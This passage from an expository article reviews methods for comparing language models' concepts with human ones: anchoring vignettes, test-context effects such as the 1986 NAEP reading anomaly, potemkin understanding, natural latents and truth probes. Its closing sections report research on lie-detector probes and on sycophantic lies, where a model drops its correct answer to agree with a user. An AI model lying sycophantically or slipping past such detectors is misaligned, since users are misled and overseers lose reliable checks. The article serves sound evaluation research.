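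Models also favor certain wordings in the answer options. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which gave models questions from the World Values Survey, found that they consistently chose "somewhat important" over "moderately important" and tended to avoid "rather important", regardless of meaning. Vignettes can correct for this bias if it affects self-ratings and vignette ratings equally. But answers sometimes changed with the spelling of "organization" or the capitalization of "God", so a small difference in wording between the self-rating and vignette questions might break response consistency. The paper reduced this problem by averaging over 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question, and doing the same for vignettes would be sensible.

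*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) anchors each point on the scale with a fixed statement. For satisfaction, the statements describe customers ranging from "frustrated and angry the entire time" to delighted. This makes the points more concrete, but it assumes that each statement marks the same point for everyone. King and colleagues consider concrete labels helpful but often insufficient.

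Vignettes have a more basic limitation for comparing concepts. They correct for differences in how respondents use the answer options, but King and colleagues assume that everyone understands the question the same way. If a person rated Ana as more honest than Carl and a model rated her as less honest, stretching the model's scale could not make the ratings match. The vignettes would then fail as anchors, but they would still show that the model orders the cases differently.

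### The reading anomaly of 1986

An anchor that works in one year can fail in the next, even if its wording stays the same. The best-known case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US students aged 9, 13 and 17 and reuses questions from earlier years to follow trends. Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores fell so steeply that the oldest students seemed to have lost about two years' growth.

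NAEP officials did not believe the drop in reading scores. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that the scores of 13-year-olds looked normal and that other reading tests showed no similar decline. The officials considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the students. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in the assessment process, but could not estimate their effect from the existing data.

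An outside panel also blamed the test, noting that students had taken the 1986 version 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more background questions (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, insisted that the decline was real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as the shift away from phonics. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast. No one could tell from the scores alone whether the students had become worse readers or the same questions had become harder.

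In 1988, NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of students. Because students from the same year took both versions, a difference between the results could show the effect of the test itself. In an analysis published in 1990, Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick concluded that reading had declined slightly by 1986 and recovered by 1988 (Rothman, 1990, *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*). The steep drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, and the report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

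NAEP had already split in two after the 1986 assessment. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the main assessment may change with the curriculum, while a separate trend assessment keeps the same booklets and procedures. But keeping questions the same does not guarantee stable anchors. A science question about acid rain, which NAEP used from 1978 to 1988, became easier, presumably because heavy news coverage taught students about the subject, not because their science skills improved.

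In Florida, moving the anchors had the opposite effect. The share of third-graders who reached the proficient level in reading rose from 67% in 2005 to 75% in 2006, then fell to 69% in 2007. Geisinger and colleagues found that the 2006 anchors appeared an average of 19 places earlier in the test than before, and that questions tended to become easier the further forward they moved. On the score scale, this looked like better reading. If scores are roughly normally distributed, an error of less than a quarter of a standard deviation would be enough to turn 67% into 75%, though Geisinger and colleagues think some of the improvement was real. They knew of no suitable formula to correct for the change in position and advised against rescoring the test.

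Context effects can also differ between groups. In *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, Mazzeo and von Davier (2008) discuss 28 reading questions that linked three rounds of this international school test. In 2000, only other reading questions came before them, but in 2003 some students answered science or mathematics questions first. Average scores varied between test booklets by much more than chance would explain, and the size of the variation differed by country. Mazzeo and von Davier recommend keeping the context constant instead of correcting for it later, because its effects are rarely predictable.

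For a language model, the context includes the instructions and all earlier messages in the conversation. A researcher who reuses anchors to test a new model should keep both the same. People and models can't have exactly the same context, but the researcher can vary the context within each group and drop anchors that are sensitive to it.

### Anchors known from training data

If a published questionnaire and its results are in the training data, a model may reproduce the typical human answer without applying the concept. The news had a similar effect on students' answers to the acid rain question.

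Suppose the strict model, which is at level 1 and has no DIF, has memorized how people answer the false promise. It now answers yes half the time, like the typical person, instead of 73% of the time. A researcher who uses the false promise as the anchor will estimate that the model is at level 0.

| Message | Model's logit | Logit predicted at level 0 | Apparent DIF effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 3 | 2 | 1 |
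| Forged quotation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| False promise (memorized) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White lie | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Flattery | −1 | −2 | 1 |

*A memorized anchor makes a strict model appear to have a different concept*

The model shares the human concept and is merely stricter, but it seems to judge four of the five messages differently from people. Only the message it memorized seems free of DIF.

Memorization can also create false agreement. If the literal model had memorized the human answers to the white lie and the flattery, it would match the typical person on all five messages, but it might still label half of new white lies deceptive.

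Memorizing correct answers makes a model look more able on an ability test. If memorization makes one of four anchors 2 logits easier for the model, its estimated level rises by about 0.5 logits when the analyst averages over the anchors. Every question the model has not seen then appears 0.5 logits harder for it than it is.

The 2026 study that compared original benchmark questions with paraphrases concluded that contamination inflates scores but rarely reorders leaderboards. This is reassuring for ranking models but not for comparing them with people. If memorization raises all models' scores by a similar amount, their order stays the same, but the gap between models and people changes.

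Exposure can also differ within a group. *SLE related Publications 2010 2022*, a list from the National Council on Measurement in Education, summarizes a study by Kim and Walker of people who took a licensing test more than once. According to the summary, the conversion that makes scores on two versions of the test comparable was essentially the same for repeaters as a whole as for first-time test takers. But when the researchers divided the repeaters by which version they had taken before, the conversions differed substantially. Averaging over all models could similarly hide differences in which anchors they have seen.

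Keeping anchors secret reduces the risk. Since 2004, Florida has used anchors that don't count toward students' scores, so the state can publish the scored questions without releasing the anchors. A researcher comparing concepts can write new anchors and keep them unpublished, though anchors sent to a company's model may still reach its developer.

The researcher can also write new messages of the same kinds as the published ones and give both sets to people and models. If people treat the two sets alike, but a model matches people only on the published set, memorization is a likely explanation.

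## Questions that only someone who understands can answer

Anchors put people and models on one scale, but most cases of a concept never appear on any questionnaire. Teachers have the same problem when they infer that a student who can define a haiku and write one understands the concept, without checking how the student would judge every other poem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* when this inference is sound for people and why it may fail for language models.

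### Keystone sets

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text, whether a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and H is the set of interpretations that people might hold, including f*. They argue that H is small because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

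A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions with this property:

if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Anyone who answers every question in S correctly must understand the concept, because each misunderstanding in H leads to a wrong answer on at least one of them. If people misunderstand a concept in k ways, k questions are always enough, since the test writer can choose one question for each misunderstanding. Sometimes one question is enough, because every misunderstanding leads to a wrong answer on it.

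The argument depends on H being small. Twenty yes-or-no cases allow 2²⁰, or about a million, different interpretations. Three correct answers still leave 2¹⁷, or 131,072, and only one of those is right. If a respondent might hold any of these interpretations, a researcher would have to ask about all twenty cases to confirm that the respondent holds the right one.

Let L be the set of interpretations that language models might hold. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone set is a valid test for models if L = H, though it is enough for every interpretation in L to also be in H. If L contains misunderstandings outside H, the keystone set may catch them, but it isn't guaranteed to. They say a model has potemkin understanding if it answers a whole keystone set correctly but has the wrong interpretation, and they call each case that such a model gets wrong a potemkin. The name comes from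 the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built.

### A model that passes and is still wrong

Suppose a message is deceptive if the sender tries to make the reader believe something that the sender thinks is false. The table includes two of the five earlier messages and the mistaken train time. In the misleading truth, a tenant who hasn't paid the rent truthfully answers a question about it with "I went to the bank this morning." In the sarcastic message, someone standing in the rain with a friend texts the friend "Lovely weather."

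| What "deceptive" means to the respondent | Plain lie | Mistaken train time | White lie | Misleading truth | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Person: anything that leaves a false belief | yes | yes (wrong) | yes | yes | no |
| Person: only deceit that harms the reader | yes | no | no (wrong) | yes | no |
| Person: only outright lies | yes | no | yes | no (wrong) | no |
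| Model: anything that, at face value, suggests what the sender knows is false | yes | no | yes | yes | yes (wrong) |

*Invented interpretations of "deceptive" and the answers they give*

The mistaken train time, the white lie and the misleading truth form a keystone set if people have only these three misunderstandings. Each catches a different one, so the test writer needs all three. The model answers these and the plain lie correctly, but it would flag every sarcastic message as deceptive.

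A test writer who tried these questions on people would probably drop the sarcasm question, because everyone gets it right. But it is the only question that shows the model doesn't understand. Choosing questions by how well they distinguish between people can therefore remove the ones a researcher needs to test models.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) gives some evidence on how far L and H overlap. When the smallest model tested got a multiple-choice question wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong option 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would give 33%. This suggests a partial overlap, but multiple-choice questions can't reveal a misunderstanding that none of the options expresses.

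### Defining 32 concepts and using them

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, assuming that a person who can clearly define a concept understands it. They asked seven models to define 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases, and graded the 224 definitions themselves. The models were right 94.2% of the time.

After a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task using that concept. In classification, the model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it wrote an instance that met extra constraints, such as including a given word. In editing, it changed or completed an example so that it fit or did not fit the concept.

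In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

The failure rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin rates, were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification error to make 1 the level of chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so 0.40 means that 40% of the attempts failed. The conference version of the paper gives an overall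 classification rate of 0.44, but its figures for the seven models average 0.55.

The results look different when separated by subject.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All responses | 28% | 40% | 40% |

*Share of responses that were wrong, without doubling. The rows for the three subjects average the rates of the seven models in the study by Mancoridis and colleagues.*

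The models could usually write examples of psychological biases but often failed to recognize them, while in game theory the pattern was reversed. The tasks suggest a simpler explanation than that every failure was a misunderstanding. A game theory example often had to meet numerical constraints, such as a payoff table in which no number appears twice, so a model could know what an equilibrium is and still get the numbers wrong. For the biases, models had to say whether each of 40 Reddit posts showed a particular bias, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

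One definition may be too easy a keystone, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated larger keystone sets that also required several correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. Larger sets helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a strict standard, because a respondent who understands the concept and slips on 5% of questions would meet it only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), if the slips are independent.

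### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that fails may have a consistent but wrong interpretation of the concept, or no stable interpretation. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. They then showed each model its own examples in a new conversation and asked whether they were instances. The incoherence score is the rate at which a model's answers disagree with its original labels, again doubled so that 1 is chance.

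The overall score was 0.22, which means models contradicted themselves on 11% of their examples. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored only 0.03. A model that contradicts itself as often as GPT-4o did doesn't fit the framework well, because no single function f describes its answers.

Self-agreement doesn't show that a model is right, either. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only 2% of its examples but failed 52% of the editing tasks. The sarcasm model in the table would be perfectly coherent. It could write a sarcastic message as an example of deception and later confirm that it was one.

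The second procedure needs no human graders. The researchers gave a model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Whenever it answered one correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. Because a model might approve everything it wrote, they also had it put a subtle error into each answer and grade that version. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, and the reported score of 0.62 is double that rate.

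Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and either error would reveal a misunderstanding. In their example, a model correctly answers that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then rejects that answer. The procedure misses cases where the model approves a wrong answer, so the true rate should be higher.

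The bound counts errors of any kind, including slips in arithmetic, so the 31% shows how often this chain of steps goes wrong, but not how often a model misunderstands a concept. Under the grading instructions, the model should accept an answer only if its reasoning is completely correct, so a strict grader may reject a right answer because of a careless explanation. A model asked to add a subtle error may also leave the answer correct, and accepting that answer would then be the correct grade but count as a potemkin.

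### Knowing a rule and following it

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the model in the ABAB example does have the relevant abilities, since it can explain the scheme and spot the failed rhyme, but that they are poorly integrated. On this view, its understanding is uneven rather than illusory. The paper adds that success is equally hard to interpret, and describes a model that judged film reviews partly by the actors' names because some names were associated with positive reviews in its training data.

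*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) has an example of both problems. The task was to write a text whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 understood this and revised its draft several times but still failed, with final counts of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. Llama 405B met the requirement by copying, which guarantees matching counts without planning. A researcher who scored only the results would have credited the wrong model with understanding.

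Sometimes the failure has a consistent direction. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), poker-playing agents stated a rule to raise if their chance of winning exceeded a threshold. One agent estimated its chance at 0.42, far above the threshold of about 0.22, but did not raise because its hand had only "marginal strength". Such misapplications made up 33.4% of Claude Haiku's errors but only 8.4% of another model's, and nearly all of Haiku's misapplications were too cautious. An agent that always errs toward caution states the right rule but acts as if it had a different one, so its definition is a poor guide to what it will do.

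Giving a model the missing knowledge doesn't always enable it to apply that knowledge. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models in Korean on questions at several levels, each requiring more application of the same knowledge. When the researchers supplied the knowledge, all but one model answered at least 83% of the middle-level questions correctly, but accuracy at the highest level ranged from 63% to 94%. The gap between knowing and applying that Mancoridis and colleagues described is therefore not limited to their tasks.

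### Do people pass their own keystones?

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorize definitions without understanding them, and that Mancoridis and colleagues give no way to prove that a keystone set is sufficient. It also criticizes the lack of a human baseline and says the doubling makes the results look worse. The post's corrected table overcorrects by also halving the generation and editing rates, which were not doubled.

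The most serious of these objections is the missing human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues selected examples of mistakes they thought people would not make, but they did not give people the tasks. If people who can define slant rhyme misjudged 15% of the examples, a definition would not be a keystone for people either, and only the difference between 15% and the models' error rate would need a special explanation. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models, which seems likely for haikus but less so for judging bias in Reddit posts.

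People make mistakes on simple questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked participants questions such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if Ali faces Chicago and then turns right. Seventy participants were later shown the questions they had got wrong again, and their first and second answers were moderately consistent, so some human errors are more than momentary slips.

The models in the 2025 study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones define concepts even more fluently, but that doesn't make definitions better keystones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) removed an essential phrase from definitions and asked models whether the results were correct. One falsified definition said that a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, but not that the failure must be in the primary element. GPT-5.2, using its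 reasoning mode, restored the missing phrase in its own notes and then accepted the definition. In 78 cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode both accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. A charitable human reader might do the same, so accepting the definition need not be a misunderstanding. But the question can't show whether the model would apply the missing condition.

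### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, most released in the second half of 2026, on questions that people find easy. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. One question is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

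The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

The models mostly failed isolated questions, whereas a model with a wrong interpretation should fail related questions together. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. But the failures were partly systematic. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and different models tended to fail the same question within a family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

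The people who wrote the four questions in a family considered them equivalent. If people also find them equally easy, a variant that only models fail has differential item functioning (DIF). Nobody has checked whether they do, because Kelly and colleagues gave people only the original questions.

Most of the failures also have little to do with concepts, since 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping keys. The failures closest to a rival interpretation are the 8% in which a model solved the familiar version of a riddle, or accepted a false premise, instead of reading what the question said.

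People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly. If the variants are equally hard and people's mistakes are independent, a person with one try at each question would get all four questions in a family right 68% of the time (0.908⁴). It is reasonable to require consistent success from software, but a person who understands a question can still fail that test.

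People and models also tended to do badly on different types of question, with accuracies that correlated at −0.64 across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models. The exact figure means little, because the two accuracies come from partly different questions and only questions that some model had failed were kept. The pattern still supports the lesson of the sarcasm example, that questions everyone answers correctly are a good place to look for models' misunderstandings.

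### Choosing cases on which the rivals disagree

A researcher should choose observations where the interpretations a model could plausibly hold give different answers, because no number of other questions can tell those interpretations apart.

Suppose every respondent slips on 5% of questions. A "no" to the sarcasm question is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable under the correct interpretation as under the model's interpretation in the table. A "yes" to the plain lie is equally probable under both, so asking about more plain lies would not distinguish them. Three different sarcastic messages, all judged correctly, favor the correct interpretation by 19³, or 6,859, to 1 if the slips are independent. Asking about the same message three times gives weaker evidence, because a quirk of its wording would affect all three answers.

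The rule requires a list of rival interpretations. A simple way to start the list is to remove or change one condition of the definition at a time. In the definition of deception used here, removing the sender's attempt to be believed gives the sarcasm model's interpretation. Changing "something that the sender thinks is false" to "something false" would make the mistaken train time deceptive. For each change, the researcher writes a case that meets every condition except the altered one. These cases avoid the problem with the falsified software definitions because the model has to apply the condition and can't simply restore it.

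The list should include known human misunderstandings. *MalruleLib* (2026) represents students' mistakes in mathematics as small programs that predict the exact wrong answer to each problem. Using programs to produce these answers is safer than asking a model to imitate a mistaken student. The models in that study solved 65.7% of the problems, but when they had seen only a mistaken student's earlier answers, they predicted the student's answer to a problem of a new form just 40.5% of the time.

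Shortcuts that usually work are another source of these questions. *BrainBench* (2026) found that models tend to give the answer that would be right in most similar-sounding situations. Walking to a nearby place is usually sensible, but not if the purpose is to wash the car. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* discusses an older example, the Winograd test, whose sentences were supposed to require common sense, such as working out whether a fallen tree or a damaged roof needs repair. A model could get this right just because roofs are repaired more often than trees. For deception, shortcuts might include an unfriendly tone, the word "secretly", or a contradiction between the message and a stated fact. The researcher then needs friendly deceptions and unfriendly honest messages.

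Finally, the researcher can look at where models disagree. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, describes the experiments on which two models differ as the most informative for diagnosis. It also found that leading models tend to struggle with the same experiments, so this method will miss a misunderstanding they share. Cases on which all the models agree with one another but not with people are therefore worth including too.

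The researcher writes down the answer that each rival on the list gives for each candidate case, as in the table, and keeps enough cases that every rival's answer differs from the correct one in several of them. To test the chosen cases, the researcher could train a model to treat sarcasm as deceptive and check whether the cases reveal the mistake. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar training, in which models learn a single misconception about algebra but still solve unaffected problems correctly.

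The same table helps in choosing anchors, since the best candidates are cases where all the rival interpretations give the same answer, such as the plain lie. An interpretation missing from the list could pass the test and also make the anchors unreliable, so the researcher should publish the list with the results. Others can then add rival interpretations and write cases that distinguish them.

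## Matching a model's internal variables to a human concept

A model can answer every chosen case correctly and still interpret the concept in a way that nobody thought to test for. A researcher with access to the model's internals can look for the concept there instead. But two systems can make the same predictions using very different internal variables, so the researcher first needs a reason to expect the model to have a counterpart to the human concept.

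### When two agents must share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for such a reason in an idealized case. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but each explains the observables with their own hidden variable, or latent. The observables are evidence about the world, not answers to a questionnaire.

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

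Pr(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = Pr(X₁ | Λ) × Pr(X₂ | Λ).

Item response models usually assume the same about θ, so that a respondent's answers to two items are related only through the respondent's level. A latent is redundant if either observable alone is enough to recover it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The color of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph, because any one patch shows the color. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it is both mediating and redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is one example. Any sizable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one chunk gives no further information about a distant one.

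Their main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent is enough because, once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's. A natural latent is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, and Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

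### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads 80% of the time and half 20%. X₁ and X₂ are separate batches of 21 tosses of that coin. The kind of coin mediates exactly, because the tosses are independent once the kind is known. It is also nearly redundant, because the majority result in a batch indicates the wrong kind only about once in 1,000 batches. Bob may think instead about how the metal is distributed in the coin, but if his variable fully explains why the two batches resemble each other, it almost completely determines the kind of coin. One toss per batch would not guarantee this, because a single toss indicates the wrong kind 20% of the time.

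In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, the bias can be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates between the batches, and the majority result is nearly redundant. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. Someone who knows the bias has no more uncertainty than that, because the second batch would add no information about the first.

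However, neither variable is fully natural. The majority does not mediate between the batches, because 900 heads in one lets us predict about 900 in the other, while the majority lets us predict only more than half. The bias is not exactly redundant, because we can estimate it from one batch only to within about 0.03.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that leaving out any one observable loses no information about the latent. If the observables are 1,000 single tosses, the bias nearly meets this condition, even though no single toss reveals it. The weaker condition works only if the two agents' latents are related solely through the observables.

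### What the theorem offers a researcher

The theorem suggests looking for separate bodies of evidence, each enough to settle whether the concept applies. For deception, one might be the notes the sender wrote beforehand, and another the sender's conduct afterward. If only the notes reveal the intention, another agent could explain everything the notes and the conduct have in common without representing the intention.

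The assumptions are strong, since people and models rarely make identical predictions and a natural latent may not exist. The agents must also agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. *Condensation and relevance* notes that natural latents and a related theory, condensation, both derive shared concepts by assuming that a few "given variables" correspond between the agents. These variables serve as anchors.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may seem, because "a function of Bob's latent" can be any function, however complicated. If Bob stores the full text of the sender's notes, and the notes determine the sender's intention, then his latent determines it too, even if he has nothing like a concept of deception. The theorem guarantees that the latent contains the information, but not that the agent uses it or that a researcher could find it.

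*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and rarely considering friendship or loyalty. Its proposed test cases include balls, one particular ball, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs, one particular dog, monogamy and consciousness. Readers suggested adding chairs, which may have little in common except that one person can sit on them, and honesty. One reader pointed out that an ant trap deceives ants, but that people would hardly call whoever set it dishonest, perhaps because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. It is hard to see which separate pieces of evidence would each be enough to settle whether something like this counts as dishonest.

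Condensation, developed by Sam Eisenstat, can handle more structure. According to *A summary of condensation*, it allows many latents, each behind a subset of the observables, and natural latents are the special case where one latent lies behind all the observables. For example, one latent could lie behind all five messages and another behind only the white lie and the flattery. In a perfect condensation, though, each observable alone must be enough to recover every latent behind it.

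### Labelled examples as anchors

In practice, researchers search for concepts inside models with probes, simple classifiers that they train on a model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each computes 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). To build a truth probe, a researcher gives the model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", labels each one true or false, records the activations h₁, h₂ and so on in one layer at the last token, and fits

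logit Pr(true) = w₀ + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Researchers call the direction defined by the probe's weights a truth direction. They usually report the probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes create the direction themselves. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored 1.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones. Training had therefore given the model something that separates the true statements from the false ones, though it need not be the concept of truth.

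The labelled statements serve as anchors, because the researcher assumes that the model's variable for truth matches the labels on them and uses them to locate it. Suppose a model stores t, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and m, which is 1 if most people believe the statement and −1 if they don't. Suppose also that m is stored twice as strongly, so the activations are t and 2m. If people judge every labelled statement correctly, then t = m throughout, and apart from a constant the probe's score is

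w₁t + 2w₂m = (w₁ + 2w₂)t.

The labels constrain only the sum w₁ + 2w₂, so more statements of the same kind cannot separate the two weights, just as more answers could not fix the origin of the scale. Most fitting methods penalize large weights, which favors the stronger signal. Here they would make w₂ twice w₁, so the score would be proportional to t + 4m.

| Statement | True | Most people believe it | Score |
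|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | −5 |
| Bats are blind | no | yes | 3 |
| Napoleon was of average height for his time | yes | no | −3 |

*Scores of a probe trained only on statements that people judge correctly (invented example)*

This probe would classify any number of new cities correctly but would get every popular misconception wrong. Adding correctly labeled misconceptions to the training data would force w₂ toward zero. Training examples, like test questions, must include cases where the rival interpretations disagree.

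### Negations, new topics and harder statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed in 2023 that a classifier could separate true from false statements using a model's activations, but Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that it failed on negated statements. In 2024, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a truth direction that carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Lennart Bürger and colleagues then described two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a statement contains "not".

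Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that how well a probe generalizes depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it worked on both kinds only in the middle layers. The early layers may register whether the city and the country belong together. This always matches the truth of affirmative statements, but not of negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which is true although the two don't belong together.

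Bao and colleagues found that transfer to negations improved with the model's capability, from success on none of six topics for Llama 2 7B to all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Some of the failures may also come from the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the signal that reverses with negation was still as strong as the general one.

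Probes also transfer poorly to statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version of this task scored 0.57 on the five-city version, but one trained on five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain the information, but along a different direction. Wording can also change the truth direction, which turned almost 90 degrees when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) likewise found that probes did worse after superficial changes to the statements, across methods, model families and datasets.

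A model may have a general representation of truth even when probes transfer poorly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logical truths, facts within fictional worlds and statements about ethical behavior. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but scored about 0.55, near chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all of these together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on each, so a general direction existed that training on the narrower sets of labels had not found. A direction found this way might still fail on a kind of lie that was missing from the training examples.

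### When truth and obedience come apart

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave eight existing probes a harder test. They had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed the character's false answer and the model's normal, true answer after the same description of the character, so that a probe could not use the description to tell the two answers apart.

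They also built tests in which truth conflicts with one other property at a time. In one, the model assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. In another, a character privately believes something false. In the compliance test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

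| Examples used to train the probe | Role-play | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
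| Simple facts, and questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

*AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B in the study by von Klinski and colleagues*

On the compliance test, seven of the eight existing probes scored below chance. The eighth scored 0.956, but its direction was often reversed, and it scored 0 when truth conflicted with the character's belief.

The last row is the researchers' own probe, which differs from the simple-facts probe in the first row mainly in its training examples. The researchers added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly and labelled each answer by whether it was factually true, so the obedient answers to these questions were labelled false. The probe's perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising because the researchers designed it with those confusions in mind. The role-play result is better evidence that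 the new examples helped. But the list of confusions is probably incomplete, because on another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests and scored only 0.171 on role-play.

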